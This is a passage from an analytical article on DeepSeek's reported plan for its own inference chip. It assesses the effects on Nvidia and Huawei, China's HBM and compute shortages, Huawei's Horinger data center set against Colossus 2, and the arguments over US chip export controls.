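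Training on Chinese chips is possible, but harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they can't get anything else. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips. If these efforts succeed, Nvidia will lose its strongest remaining position with Chinese developers because of Huawei and other makers of training chips, not because of DeepSeek's inference chip.

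A DeepSeek chip could still hurt Nvidia indirectly, because engineers who write software for the chip won't be using CUDA. But Huawei's Ascend chips already have that effect on a much larger scale.

### DeepSeek as a Huawei customer

Huawei has more to lose. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). At $20,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, about 6% of a year's sales in China's AI chip market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have enough memory, including smuggled memory, for about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so the plan would use about half of it.

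An inference chip would replace only some of those Ascends. If DeepSeek kept using about 70% of its computing power for training, about 48,000 of the 160,000 chips, worth a little under $1 billion, would run inference.

Huawei could easily sell 48,000 chips to other buyers now. It put off selling its AI systems abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026).

Competition for supplies could hurt Huawei sooner than a lost order. DeepSeek would probably need SMIC to make its processors, and perhaps CXMT to supply HBM. Any wafers or memory stacks that went to DeepSeek would be unavailable to Huawei, leaving it with fewer Ascend chips to sell.

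Once Huawei's Ascend chips are easier to get, DeepSeek could also press Huawei for lower prices if it has a working chip of its own. Other buyers could do the same if DeepSeek sells them its chip. While Ascends are scarce, DeepSeek and Huawei need each other and have good reasons to avoid an open conflict.

### Whether another design makes China more self-sufficient

DeepSeek already runs a large part of its service on Huawei chips. If it replaced them with its own, it would depend less on Huawei, but China would depend on foreign technology about as much as before. China would gain only if the new chip gave it more computing power, and a new design doesn't give SMIC more machines or CXMT more memory.

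A design can, however, get more out of each wafer. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, shrinking a die by 36% caused almost no loss of decode speed. If DeepSeek could do the same with a 400 mm² die, reducing it to 256 mm², a wafer would provide about 120 working dies instead of 50 at the defect rate assumed earlier for SMIC. More of the smaller dies would fit on the wafer, and a larger share of them would work. The processors from one wafer could then do about 2.3 times as much decoding.

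This gain requires more HBM, which is what limits Chinese production now. Each of the 120 dies would need as much HBM as each of the 50 did, so the extra dies would be useless if the supply were fixed. Huawei's 950DT also already achieves much of this saving. It has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and slightly more memory bandwidth, which is close to the balance in the simulated decode chip.

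Smaller dies could become more valuable by the time DeepSeek has a chip to manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, the speed of Chinese processors and the number that SMIC can make will matter more.

A chip without HBM could add capacity sooner, because it could use memory and production lines that Huawei might not use for its Ascend chips. This version of the project would add the most to China's total computing power.

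A Chinese design can also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 (510,000 of 1.5 million) use HBM that was stockpiled from abroad or smuggled. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at a meeting in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Liang also attended the meeting. DeepSeek's chip would help with that goal only if its orders gave Chinese suppliers of memory, packaging or design software a reason to expand or improve.

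### Several designs or a few

One reason to have many chip designers is that if Huawei misses a release date or a design fails, companies with other chips can carry on. Competition should also hold down prices and give Huawei a reason to fix its software. Different jobs suit different chips, so a developer that knows its own models might find a cheap design that Huawei wouldn't make because it has to serve everyone.

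But each additional design spreads China's few experienced chip engineers more thinly. Software may suffer the most, because developers spread over six platforms find and report fewer of the bugs on each than they would if they all used one, so fewer get fixed. Epoch AI's complaints about Chinese chip software suggest that no Chinese company has yet built a platform as dependable as CUDA.

Sales volumes also favor a small number of designs. T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped an average of about 130,000 chips each in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of 260,000. A $2 billion chip project would need roughly that many chips to break even if each one saved its user $8,000. DeepSeek would struggle to reach that number on its own.

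Another chip design would split the industry less if shared software such as TileLang and DeepInfer also worked well on Cambricon's and Alibaba's chips. This software wouldn't help with the shortage of HBM, though.

### Huawei's Horinger site and the largest US data center

Satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, show how far China is behind in AI computing. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

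Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated how much heat they could remove, which limits how much electricity the computers inside can use. They looked for moving fans and water vapor to tell which buildings were running. Then they used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the racks. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match 81,000 H100s.

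The estimate's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger. Another building at Horinger was due to open in December, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s there in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. China's shortage is mainly in chips, not in buildings or electricity. It has over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

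If DeepSeek installs all 160,000 of its 950DTs, the new site will have about as much computing power as Horinger has now. 50,000 custom chips as fast as the 950DT would add the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. That would matter to DeepSeek's users, but it is only about 2% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### The argument over export controls

Supporters of the export controls can treat the project as a sign that the controls work. DeepSeek built its reputation on software but is now looking into chip design, which is slow and expensive, and Liang has said that the chip bans are the company's main problem. Because the US also restricts chipmaking tools and HBM, DeepSeek would have to use a foundry and memory makers that are years behind the best. The November rule adds to these limits by narrowing how foreign foundries can accept orders from designers without US approval.

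The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the broader case for keeping the controls. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this, since three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. The article also claims that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. That is much harder to accept, because by Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, thirteen times as much would be enough.

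Critics of the export controls see the project as another competitor that the controls helped create. Huang argues that the US can protect its security and still compete for Chinese customers, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia would gain if Washington agreed, but Huawei did grow quickly after the controls removed its strongest competitor, and Chinese developers who had been content with CUDA began paying to make other chips work.

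Companies that face no export controls also design inference chips. OpenAI and Meta can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford and have still built their own, and Alibaba founded T-Head four years before the first controls. DeepSeek might have wanted its own chip even without the controls, to lower its costs. The controls probably made the project more urgent and certainly made it harder to carry out.

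Beijing's refusal of the H200 is better evidence, and it complicates both sides' arguments. Critics of the export controls wanted Washington to allow sales so that Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia, but when it did, Beijing kept most of the chips out. They can reply that the offer came too late, after years of restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Supporters have to accept that part of the shortage they attribute to the controls is now Beijing's choice, because China is limiting its own access to good chips.

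The debate also combines two policies that would affect DeepSeek's chip differently. Selling finished Nvidia chips to China would reduce DeepSeek's need for its own design, if Beijing let them in. Restricting chip-making tools and HBM makes that design slower and more expensive to produce. A person could consistently support both H200 sales and the tool restrictions. Some US senators want tighter limits on both chips and equipment, with bills that would let Congress review licenses for chip sales and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US equipment limits.

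CSIS concluded in 2025 that export controls could slow China's chip industry but not stop it, and could slow it only if smuggling was prevented and Huawei and SMIC were kept from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. Since then, DeepSeek has moved much of its inference to Huawei chips, though it has apparently continued to train on Nvidia's. The controls have therefore been less effective against inference, which DeepSeek's own chip would handle, than against training.
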